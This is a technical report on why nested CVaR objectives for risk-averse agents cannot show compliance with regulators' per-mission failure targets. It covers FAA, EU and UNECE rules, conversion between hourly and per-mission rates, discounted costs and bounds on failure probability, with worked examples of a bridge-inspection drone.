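# Checking Agents That Optimize Risk Objectives Against Safety Targets for Whole Missions

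## What failure targets and agents' risk objectives measure

Regulators of hazardous machines often set a maximum probability of failure, such as one in 10,000 missions, or a maximum number of failures per hour of operation. Anyone who wants to put such a machine into service must show that it stays within the limit, usually by presenting a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

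Some of these machines now run on agents, programs that choose their own actions step by step under uncertainty. Engineers make an agent cautious by having it minimize a risk measure, a number that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, instead of the mission's average cost. Many designs apply the measure afresh at every step, and nested conditional value at risk (nested CVaR) is a common choice.

Suppose an auditor sets a limit of one failure in 10,000 missions, and a developer offers an agent that minimizes nested CVaR. The auditor can't tell from this objective whether the agent meets the limit, because nested CVaR and the probability of failure measure different things. A low value of one can occur with a high or low value of the other. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

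### Missions, costs and failure events

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state; for a drone inspecting a bridge, the state might be its position, its battery charge and the wind. The agent chooses an action, incurs a cost, and the system moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on what the agent has observed. A mission is one complete run, from start to end state, and its total cost is the sum C1 + C2 + … + CT over its T steps.

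This report uses costs, so higher values are worse. Much of the machine-learning literature uses returns, where higher values are better and the dangerous outcomes are in the lower tail. Formulas written for returns therefore need a change of sign before they can be compared with a failure limit.

The failure event needs its own exact definition, such as "a rotor touches the structure at any time between take-off and landing". The event either happens in a mission or does not. Total cost may combine delay, energy, wear and repairs, so two missions with the same total can differ in whether a rotor touched the structure. A cost function does not necessarily include the failure event, so an auditor has to check whether it does and how much weight the event gets.

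### Risk measures

A risk measure turns the distribution of an uncertain cost into one number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money, before the robot goes out, to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the potential costs. The size of the deposit is the risk. An agency indifferent to risk would ask for the average cost, and a very cautious one would ask for the worst possible cost. Neither suits a self-driving car, because a car that doesn't crash on average may still crash too often for its passengers, and a car that must never crash could not be driven at all.

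Two widely used measures lie between these extremes. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability no greater than α. CVaR at level α is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases.

If a mission's cost is 0 in 90% of cases, 10 in 8% and 100 in 2%, its average cost is 2.8. At α = 5%, VaR is 10, because the cost exceeds 10 in only 2% of cases but exceeds 0 in 10%. The worst 5% of cases consists of the 2% with a cost of 100 and another 3% with a cost of 10, so CVaR is (2 × 100 + 3 × 10) / 5 = 46. If the highest cost increases from 100 to 1,000, CVaR rises to 406, but VaR stays at 10 and the probability that the cost exceeds 50 stays at 2%.

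Limiting the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount z is the same as requiring VaR at that probability level to be at most z. Both conditions ignore how far the cost exceeds z in the bad cases, whereas CVaR takes this into account. Shapiro and Li (2026) prove a general form of this contrast in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. Shifting an arbitrarily small amount of probability to a sufficiently extreme outcome can change CVaR by any amount, but VaR hardly moves as long as the shifted probability is smaller than its level. Whether this counts for or against CVaR depends on the application. Majumdar and Pavone consider probability limits suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but unsuitable where the severity of the outcome varies. A regulator's failure target concerns a yes-or-no event.

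CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, and developers often cite this as a point in its favour. Coherence means four properties, which the imaginary deposit makes fairly intuitive:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
- A certain extra cost raises the deposit by that same amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- The deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

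VaR does not satisfy the last of these. Suppose two independent robots each have a 4% chance of incurring a cost of 100 and otherwise incur none. At α = 5% each has a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one incurs the cost is 7.84%, so their combined VaR is 100. Coherence is a sensible requirement for a measure that adds up money, but it has no bearing on whether an agent fails less often than once in 10,000 missions.

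Texts differ on which side of the distribution α refers to. The lecture notes *DP for dynamic risk measures*, updated in May 2026, put 1 − α where the CVaR definition above has α, so 0.95 means the worst 5%. An auditor who reads "CVaR at 0.95" under this convention as the worst 95% will mistake a cautious agent for one that is almost indifferent to risk.

### One risk value for the mission, or one at every step

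A designer can apply a risk measure ρ to a mission in two ways. The total-outcome objective applies it once, to the whole sum as seen from the start:

ρ(C1 + C2 + … + CT)

The nested objective applies a risk measure at each step to the risk value of the next:

ρ1(ρ2(… ρT(C1 + C2 + … + CT) …))

A nested risk measure is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost measure, ρT, evaluates only the last step, given the earlier ones. Its result depends on how those earlier steps went, so it is uncertain, and it becomes the input to the next measure out. The outermost measure, ρ1, produces a single number. In nested CVaR, every measure is CVaR, usually at the same level.

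Total-outcome CVaR and nested CVaR can give different figures for the same mission. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives an example with two steps and an even chance between two transitions at each. The mission has four equally likely outcomes, and the worst two cost 2 and 4. Total-outcome CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst half of the outcomes, which gives 3. Nested CVaR at the same α assumes the worse transition at each step, which gives 4. Neither figure gives the probability of the outcome that costs 4, which is one quarter.

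Compounding of this kind can make an agent very cautious. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent with nested CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. Compounding also makes the resulting risk value hard to interpret. In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012) observe that even when every step uses the same measure, the composed measure has no immediate relation to the original and is not always larger than it. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) describes nested measures as "typically hard to interpret" and gives interpretability as the main appeal of measures applied to the total outcome.

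Designers like nested risk objectives mainly because they can solve them. Adding a known cost to an uncertain one raises a coherent risk measure by exactly that amount, so the nested formula can be computed by backward recursion. The recursion starts at the end of the mission, where the remaining risk is zero. At each earlier step, it adds the cost of each action in each state to the risk measure of the next state's value, then keeps the action with the lowest total for that state. The resulting policy needs only the current state to choose an action.

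Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that total-outcome CVaR depends on entire trajectories, so the classical approach adds a continuous variable to the original model's state. This variable can be the cost accumulated so far.

Nested CVaR is also attractive for agents that learn from experience. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, train agents on it directly from sampled transitions, without a model of the environment. Their objective discounts the future, so a failure late in the mission weighs less than the same failure early on, whereas a per-mission target counts both equally. The literature also has two definitions of the nested objective for policies that choose actions at random. One counts that randomness as part of the risk, while the other, which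 Luo and Delage adopt, averages over it. Listing the objective as "nested CVaR" on a data sheet therefore does not fully specify what the agent minimizes.

### Time consistency

The other argument for nesting, one of principle, is time consistency. A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever it ranks one plan as no riskier than another in every situation that may arise next, it also ranks that plan as no riskier now. Total-outcome objectives can violate this, as Iancu and colleagues show with an example using two coin tosses.

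The choice is between a sure cost of 50 and an uncertain cost, which is 100 if two coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. The probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same on both tosses, but nobody knows which. The risk measure is the higher of the expected costs under these two probabilities. It is a coherent measure, though not CVaR.

Before the first toss, the two tosses differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under either bias, so the uncertain cost has a rating of 48 and looks better than the sure cost of 50. If the first toss is heads, the uncertain cost is incurred when the second is tails. The worse bias makes that 60% likely, so the rating rises to 60. If the first toss is tails, the cost is incurred when the second is heads, which the other bias makes 60% likely, so the rating is again 60. A planner who follows this measure therefore chooses the uncertain cost while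 knowing that, whatever the first toss shows, the sure cost will then have the better rating under the same measure.

The preference flips because the measure must use the same bias for both branches at the start, but after the toss it uses the worst bias for whichever branch has come up. A nested objective uses the worst bias for each branch from the start. Both branches are then rated 60, so the gamble is also rated 60 at the start, and the sure 50 ranks better at both times. The other remedy is precommitment, which means sticking to the original plan regardless and has its own difficulties once a mission is under way.

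Rojas and Lee suggest testing for time consistency by asking whether new information can change an agent's judgment of how risky one option is relative to another. This test is slightly too strict, because an agent can rank two plans differently after bad news without being inconsistent. The agent is inconsistent when its ranking would flip whatever the news turned out to be.

Time consistency describes how a policy relates to a chosen set of risk measures. It doesn't measure how often the policy fails, so it shouldn't be read as a safety property. Shapiro and Li show that, under mild conditions (chiefly that no other policy is uniformly better), one can construct step-by-step risk measures that make a given policy time-consistent.

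### Failure probability is an expectation

The auditor's quantity is much easier to work with mathematically than the developer's because it is an ordinary expectation. Let F be 1 if the failure event happens during the mission and 0 if it does not. The average of F over all possible missions is the probability of failure, and the target is a limit on that average.

Applying an expectation step by step gives the same answer as applying it once to the total outcome, which is not true of most other risk measures. Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, only the expectation and the worst case can be written as compositions of this kind. Dropping the scaling property of coherence admits one more family, the entropic risk measures. Because failure probability is an expectation, its total-outcome and nested versions are equal.

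They also lead to a simple recursion. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, derive it for the probability of staying safe, and turned round to count failures it runs as follows. Fix the policy π, and let f(t, s) be the probability of failure from state s at step t onward. If s is a failure state, f(t, s) = 1. If the mission has ended safely, f = 0. In every other case

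f(t, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · f(t + 1, s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is a weighted average of the failure probabilities one step later, and the value at the start is the number that the regulator limits.

Suppose the bridge drone has a 1% chance of damaging a sensor on the way out. The rest of the mission fails with probability 0.00002 if the sensor works and 0.005 if it is damaged. The failure probability at the start is therefore 0.99 × 0.00002 + 0.01 × 0.005, or about 0.00007, which is below the limit of 0.0001.

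For the same drone, the developer computes nested CVaR at α = 1%, with a cost of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, and treats the flight after the outward leg as one step. From the state with a damaged sensor, half of the worst 1% of cases are failures, so the value there is 0.5. At the start, the worst 1% of cases are exactly those with a damaged sensor, so the value is also 0.5. If the drone with a working sensor becomes fifty times as likely to fail, with probability 0.001, the nested value at the start is still 0.5, but the overall failure probability rises to about 0.00104, about ten times the limit. The same objective value can therefore occur whether the drone passes or fails the audit, even when the cost function counts only failure.

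The failure target itself adds little difficulty. Given a model of the system, the recursion above is enough to evaluate a fixed policy, and an agent that only minimizes failure probability can choose its actions with nearly the same recursion. However, the state must contain enough information to recognize a failure. If failure means that accumulated cost exceeds a budget, position and speed are not enough. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) recovers the recursion in this case by adding the remaining budget to the state.

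The problem becomes difficult when the agent must minimize something else, such as time or fuel, while keeping the failure probability under Δ, the highest the regulator accepts. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, find that ordinary backward recursion still works if the agent's objective includes a fixed penalty per unit of failure probability. With a hard limit instead, how much risk the agent may take in one branch of the mission depends on how much it takes in all the others, and the current state doesn't record that. Their exact solution adds an entire function to the state, which makes the problem far harder to compute.

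## Restating a regulator's target as a property of whole missions

An auditor can compare a policy's failure probability with a regulator's limit only if both refer to the same event, the same stretch of operation and the same range of missions. Official limits rarely come in that form. Many count failures per hour, some count deaths, and the newest international rules for driverless vehicles set no number at all. Whichever applies, the developer has to turn it into one inequality that someone can check:

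Pr(the failure event happens at any time in the mission, under policy π) ≤ Δ

The safety criteria for two Mars landings came close to this form. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how ground operators for NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course before it entered the atmosphere. They checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a preset threshold, which was 91% for Spirit (Δ = 0.09) and 96% for Opportunity (Δ = 0.04). The "mission" here is only the landing, given the spacecraft's situation when the operators made the decision, so a launch failure would not count towards either figure. NASA's commercial crew programme set a limit for a longer period. The probability of losing the crew could be at most 1 in 270 for a 210-day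 mission to the International Space Station.

### What counts as the failure event

Airliner certification has the best-known numerical target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets a target for catastrophic failure conditions of an average probability per flight hour "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less. Catastrophic means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and many combinations of broken parts may cause it.

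The FAA provides the one-in-a-billion figure only for "statistically controllable" hazards, such as hardware failures that occur at a measurable rate. For mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, the agency relies on the rigour of the development process, and it considers pilots' errors infeasible to quantify as probabilities. If an agent steers a sound aircraft into a bridge, its bad choice resembles a design mistake or a pilot's misjudgment, and the circular gives no probability for either. A developer who applies the figure to an agent's decisions is therefore extending it to a new kind of event, which may be reasonable but requires the regulator's agreement.

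Besides meeting the figure, compliance requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. A separate rule covers latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur.

For the bridge drone, the event was "a rotor touches the structure at any time between take-off and landing". Even this definition leaves open whether a touch counts if it causes no damage, or if a human pilot took over two seconds earlier. If the definition excludes missions with a takeover, an agent can meet the target by handing over control whenever a collision is imminent. The developer and the regulator should settle such cases before anyone computes a probability.

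### The unit

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times the failure condition is predicted to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, applicants usually calculate the probability for a typical flight of mean duration and divide it by that duration.

European rules for driverless vehicles also use hours, but they count deaths. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests "10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation" as an indicative figure for bringing such systems to market. That is one death per ten million hours, which a fleet of 1,000 vehicles each operating ten hours a day would reach in about 2.7 years. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they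 can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but did not change the footnote.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has two units. It assigns each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, one of four safety integrity levels (SIL). If the function has to act no more than once a year, its limit is a probability of dangerous failure per demand. If it acts more often or continuously, the limit is a frequency per hour. The bands in the 2010 edition are:

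| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A limit per demand constrains the safety function but not how often the agent uses it. If a drone's emergency brake fails once in 1,000 uses and the agent needs it in one mission out of 20, brake failures contribute 0.00005 to the failure probability per mission. With the same brake, an agent that flies closer to the structure and needs the brake in one mission out of five raises this to 0.0002, twice the drone's limit of 0.0001.

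The most recent rules let manufacturers choose the numerical target. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One is a regulation for approving vehicles, numbered 185 (UNECE, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the technical regulation, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

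The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A proposed clarification to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply this benchmark, provided they explain their method. One way to quantify it is to use the crash rate of a suitable group of drivers. If they have two injury crashes per million kilometres on the roads in question, a ten-kilometre ride has a limit of 0.00002. The result depends heavily on who is in that group and where they drive, so the manufacturer has to justify both choices in the safety case.

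### The range of missions

A failure probability per mission is an average over the missions the agent will fly. If μ(s) is the share of missions that start in state s, and f is the failure probability from the recursion given earlier, the inequality becomes

Σ μ(s) · f(1, s) ≤ Δ

where the sum runs over all starting states. Anything that is fixed before take-off and affects the risk, such as the day's weather or the type of bridge, belongs in s.

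The choice of μ can determine whether the drone passes. If the drone fails with probability 0.00002 on calm days and 0.0006 on gusty days, and one day in ten is gusty, its average failure probability is 0.000078 and it passes. But a bridge inspection on a gusty day still carries six times the permitted risk.

Aviation practice limits this kind of averaging. The FAA tells applicants that they should usually assign a probability of 1 to a condition the aircraft is designed for, such as flight in cloud or landing in very poor visibility. For certain other conditions, it publishes probabilities that applicants may use without further justification, such as one flight in 100 for a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing. If a drone regulator assigned gusty days a probability of 1, a drone approved for them would have to meet the limit on those days alone, and this one would fail.

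### From hours to missions

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, however long the mission has already lasted. Divide a mission of T hours into n short intervals, each with a failure probability of about λT/n. The probability of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the intervals shrink. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

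For a limit of 0.0002 failures per hour and a mission of half an hour, λT is 0.0001 and P is 0.000099995. At such low values, multiplying the rate by the duration is accurate enough, and it is conservative because λT is always higher than P. The difference is larger on long missions. For an unmanned ship that fails once in 10,000 hours and spends 2,000 hours at sea, λT is 0.2 but P is 0.181. Conversely, a per-mission limit of Δ corresponds to an hourly rate of −ln(1 − Δ)/T.

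Converting a rate per hour into a probability per mission requires the average duration of the missions the rate came from. The FAA's table of accepted probabilities lists some events both per flight and per flight hour. A lavatory fire has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which implies flights of about 1.7 hours. Exceeding the maximum operating speed has a probability of 2 × 10⁻³ per flight and 3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, which implies flights of about 6.7 hours. The two events' figures come from different studies, presumably with different samples of flights. Using one study's flight duration to convert the other's rate would give a result wrong by a factor of four.

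### Where a constant rate misleads

Few agents face the same danger throughout a mission. The bridge drone may spend 28 minutes in transit with almost no risk and two minutes close to the structure at a rate of 0.003 failures per hour. Its failure probability is then about 0.0001, and its average rate over the half hour is 0.0002 per hour. If the client asks for six minutes of close inspection within the same half hour, the probability triples, but a calculation from the old average rate still gives 0.0001. The remedy is to give each phase j its own rate and duration:

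P = 1 − exp(−(λ1T1 + λ2T2 + … + λnTn))

The FAA calculates the probability that a component fails during a flight in essentially this way. For failure conditions that matter only in certain phases, it does not let applicants average the probability over the whole flight. They must divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length, and compare the result with the hourly limit. Suppose an automatic landing system fails catastrophically on five landings in a billion. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which looks acceptable. Under the FAA's rule it is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is too high even with the factor of three that the FAA accepts as "on the order of" the limit.

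Hourly rates also give a learning agent a bad incentive, because it can lower the rate by making the mission longer. A drone that fails in 0.00012 of its half-hour missions has a rate of 0.00024 per hour. If it adds a ten-minute wait somewhere safe to each mission, the rate drops to 0.00018 and meets a limit of 0.0002, although the drone is just as likely to strike a bridge on each mission. A developer should therefore convert an hourly target into a per-mission limit, using an agreed mission length, before training starts.

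Missions of unequal length cause a different error. The FAA's example is a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than the average. Suppose half of all flights last two hours and half last ten, leaks start at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the fluid runs out seven hours after a leak starts. A flight of the mean duration, six hours, never runs out of fluid. A ten-hour flight does if the leak starts in the first three hours, which has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The average across the fleet is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, 25 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. In such cases the FAA requires a better flight model than one that uses the mean duration.

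Even with a constant failure rate, a target "per mission" may apply to the average mission or to each mission, and the developer has to ask the regulator which. At 0.0002 failures per hour, a 50-minute mission has a failure probability of about 0.00017 and a ten-minute mission about 0.00003. If there are equally many of each, the average mission is at the limit of 0.0001, but every 50-minute mission exceeds it.

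### Several failure events under one target

According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s derived the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing up a larger one. They put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of such accidents to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

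The figure therefore applies to one failure condition, so its strictness depends on how the analyst divides failures into conditions. Treating "the agent crashes the aircraft for any reason" as a single condition sets a far stricter target than the original, while a developer who lists collisions with towers, cables and cranes separately allows three times as many collisions as one who groups them.

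A total limit for the mission avoids this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If the drone's limit of 0.0001 covers striking the bridge, falling into the river and hitting a person, the developer can allot 0.00005, 0.00003 and 0.00002 to them, and an agent that stays within each share also stays within the total. When one event often leads to another, as when a drone hits the bridge and then falls into the river, the sum counts some missions twice, so limiting it is stricter than necessary. The developer can avoid this by counting each failed mission once.

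### Discounted training costs

After all this, the training objective may still use a different unit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the constrained Markov decision process as the prevalent approach for agents that must learn by trial and error within safety limits. Its standard constraint is a limit d on the expected discounted cost:

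E[c0 + γc1 + γ²c2 + …] ≤ d

Here ct is the safety cost at step t, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts for about 0.7% of its cost (0.99⁵⁰⁰). An agent that makes ten decisions a second reaches step 500 after 50 seconds.

Two policies show the effect when failure has a cost of 1. One fails in 0.0002 of its missions, always at step 10, and has a discounted cost of 0.00018. The other fails in 0.01 of its missions, always at step 500, and has a discounted cost of 0.00007. With d set to 0.0001, the first policy violates the constraint and the second satisfies it, even though the second fails 50 times as often. Raising the penalty for failure doesn't change this ranking, because it multiplies both discounted costs by the same factor.

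The discounted cost equals the failure probability of different missions, ones that can end at random. Suppose a mission has a 1% chance of ending safely at each step, for reasons unrelated to the agent. The probability that it has not ended this way by step t is 0.99ᵗ, which is the weight that discounting with γ = 0.99 gives to a failure at that step. Training with this γ therefore controls the failure probability of missions that last 100 steps on average. If the developer later doubles the number of decisions per second and leaves γ unchanged, those missions become half as long in real time.

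When no mission lasts beyond step T, a developer can keep the discount and get a valid limit by setting d to Δγᵀ. Every failure adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so the failure probability cannot exceed Δ. For 500 steps and Δ = 0.0001, however, d becomes 0.00000066, and a policy whose failures come early would have to be about 150 times safer than the regulator requires. Setting γ to 1 for the safety cost is simpler and exact for missions of finite length. The agent must also incur the cost only once per mission, which the developer can ensure by ending the simulated mission at the first failure. Otherwise, if a rotor stays in contact with the bridge for 20 steps and each step adds 1, the sum counts steps in contact instead of failed missions.

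### Frequency and severity

So far, failure has been a yes-or-no event with a limit on how often it may happen. Some regulators also limit how much harm results, which requires measuring the size of the loss.

The FAA's approach, which lies in between, sorts failure conditions into classes by severity and limits the frequency of each class. The limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major conditions, which may involve injuries, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones, which may kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. Within a class, the limit doesn't depend on the number of victims, so an accident with two deaths has the same limit as one with 300. An agent can meet such a target with one probability limit per class, without using a risk measure of the total loss.

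Expected-casualty targets limit the average number of victims. The FAA's launch-licensing rule, Part 450, as issued in 2020, limits expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch. A one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty meets this limit, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of 100. The European figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour works the same way. Every fatal crash kills at least one person, so a vehicle that meets this target has at most 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour. That crash rate isn't always low enough to meet the target, because an automated coach that kills five people in an average fatal crash may have only 2 × 10⁻⁸ such crashes per hour. These targets use the plain expectation, so the backward recursion for failure probability still works if the number of victims replaces the 1 for failure.

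A frequency-severity curve is more demanding. It sets a separate limit for every number of victims N:

Pr(N or more casualties in the mission) ≤ g(N)

where g falls as N rises. If g falls faster than 1/N, the curve treats one accident with 100 victims as worse than 100 accidents with one victim each. Each point on the curve is a limit on value at risk for the mission's total casualties.

None of these official limits applies to CVaR. A regulator could write one that does, for example by requiring that the worst 0.01% of missions average no more than two casualties. The quantity to check would then be the total-outcome CVaR of the number of casualties at α = 0.0001, not the nested CVaR.

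## What a nested objective implies about failure probability

Auditors who need to check that Pr(failure) ≤ Δ will often find that the developer's agent already minimizes nested CVaR and that the developer has recorded the nested value. In general, this value can't show whether the agent meets the target, since the bridge drone's nested value was 0.5 both when the drone met its limit and when it missed the limit by a factor of ten. Some inferences from the value are still valid, and their usefulness depends mainly on what the cost function contains.

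### When failure is the only cost

Suppose a mission costs 1 if the failure event happens and nothing otherwise. CVaR averages the worst fraction α of cases, so it is never lower than the average over all cases. At the last step, the nested value from each state is therefore at least the failure probability from that state. One step earlier, the recursion takes the CVaR of those values. Raising a cost can't lower CVaR, so the result is at least the CVaR of the corresponding failure probabilities. That in turn is at least their average, which is the failure probability from the earlier state. Repeating the argument back to take-off, and writing v for the nested value there, gives

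Pr(failure) ≤ v

If the model is right, a nested value at or below Δ therefore proves that the policy meets the target, but a policy with a value above Δ may or may not meet it.

The proof holds only if v is the value of the policy used on the mission, and any approximation of v must not underestimate it. The cost must also be undiscounted, because discounting can push v below the failure probability.

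At α = 1, CVaR is the plain average and v is the failure probability. Lowering α can only raise v, so an auditor who trusts the model gains nothing from a lower α. That auditor can prove the target is met more directly by computing the failure probability than by using nested CVaR.

### When the cost includes other things

Most cost functions also charge for time, energy or wear. If failure costs K and no cost is negative, every failed mission has a total cost of at least K. The average total cost is then at least K times the failure probability, and v is at least that average, so

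Pr(failure) ≤ v / K

Suppose the drone's flights always take 30 minutes at a cost of 1 per minute, and K is 10,000. Even if the drone never fails, v is 30 and the bound v/K is 0.003, which is 30 times the limit of 0.0001. A higher K makes flight time add less to the bound, but it also raises v if the drone can fail. However large K is, v/K never falls below the nested value that the same policy has when failure is the only cost.

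A sharper version subtracts the costs that every mission incurs. If each successful mission costs at least m and each failed one at least K, with K above m, then

Pr(failure) ≤ (v − m) / (K − m)

With m = 30 and v = 30.5, this gives 0.5/9,970, or about 0.00005, and the drone passes. But real flight times vary, and nested CVaR gives extra weight to bad outcomes at every step, which accumulates, so v is usually well above m. The developer can avoid the problem by keeping the policy fixed and rerunning the recursion with failure as the only cost.

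The simple bound v/K fails if the agent earns rewards, which are negative costs. Suppose a completed inspection has a cost of −5, α is 0.1, and the drone fails at a single step with probability 0.00005. The nested value is about 0, so using v/K would suggest that the drone never fails. The sharper formula still works and, with m = −5, gives a bound of 0.0005.

### Failures that need several events

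Even with a failure-only cost, v can be far above the failure probability. Suppose the drone can inspect a pier by two routes. On the sheltered route, it hits the bridge only if a gust catches it, its stabilizer then fails, and its emergency brake fails after that. Each event has a probability of 1% given the ones before, so the failure probability is 0.000001. On the direct route, it touches a cable with probability 0.00005.

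At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of cases at each stage of the sheltered route includes the whole 1%, so the CVaR at each stage is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The value over three stages is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The direct route has only one stage, so its value is 0.00005/0.1 = 0.0005.

| Route | Failure probability | Total-outcome CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered (three 1% events) | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
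| Direct (one event) | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

An agent that minimizes nested CVaR takes the direct route, which fails 50 times as often. Total-outcome CVaR ranks the routes correctly because, for a cost that counts only failure, it equals the failure probability divided by α, as long as that probability is no higher than α.

With the two routes, the nested objective leads the agent to the catastrophic state more often than total-outcome CVaR does. This is a counterexample to the common intuition, repeated in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), that total-outcome CVaR favours actions that perform better in general, while nested CVaR keeps the agent out of catastrophic states.

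The reversal matters because engineers often make machines safe by adding independent backups. A backup that fails with probability p multiplies the failure probability by p but the nested value by p/α. If p is α or more, the nested value doesn't fall. For example, at α = 0.1, a backup brake that works nine times out of ten cuts collisions by 90% but doesn't lower the nested value.

Compounding is much milder when failure can happen at any step without a preceding event. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, study a chain of steps with the same probability of disaster at each, and find that nested CVaR multiplies that probability by 1/α. Suppose a drone makes 500 decisions per mission, each with a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of a collision. It fails in 0.00001 of its missions, and at α = 0.1 its nested value is just under 0.0001. The drone passes, but an auditor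 who relied on the nested value would in effect demand a drone ten times safer than the regulator does.

Different kinds of failure can produce the same value v. If chance enters the mission at k steps, the failure probability can be anywhere between αᵏv and v. For k = 3, α = 0.1 and v = 0.001, this range is one in a million to one in a thousand.

### Nested CVaR does not bound total-outcome CVaR

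Nested CVaR can be higher or lower than the CVaR of the whole mission's cost, so a developer can't assume it is a cautious substitute. In Rigter's two-step example it was higher, at 4 compared with 3. Iancu and colleagues also heard from managers who felt that nesting gave "overly conservative" assessments because it compounds risk over time.

Suppose an agent's cost depends on a fair coin flip. After heads, the cost is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. After tails, it is 4 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the worst half of all missions consists of the 5% that cost 10 and the 45% that cost 4, so total-outcome CVaR is (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 4)/0.5 = 4.6. Nested CVaR is first computed separately for each side of the coin, which gives 0.1 × 10/0.5 = 2 after heads and 4 after tails. Tails is the worse half of the coin's outcomes, so the nested value is 4.0.

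The nested calculation discards the heads branch, which contains the highest cost. If that cost doubles to 20, total-outcome CVaR rises to 5.6, but the nested value stays at 4.0.

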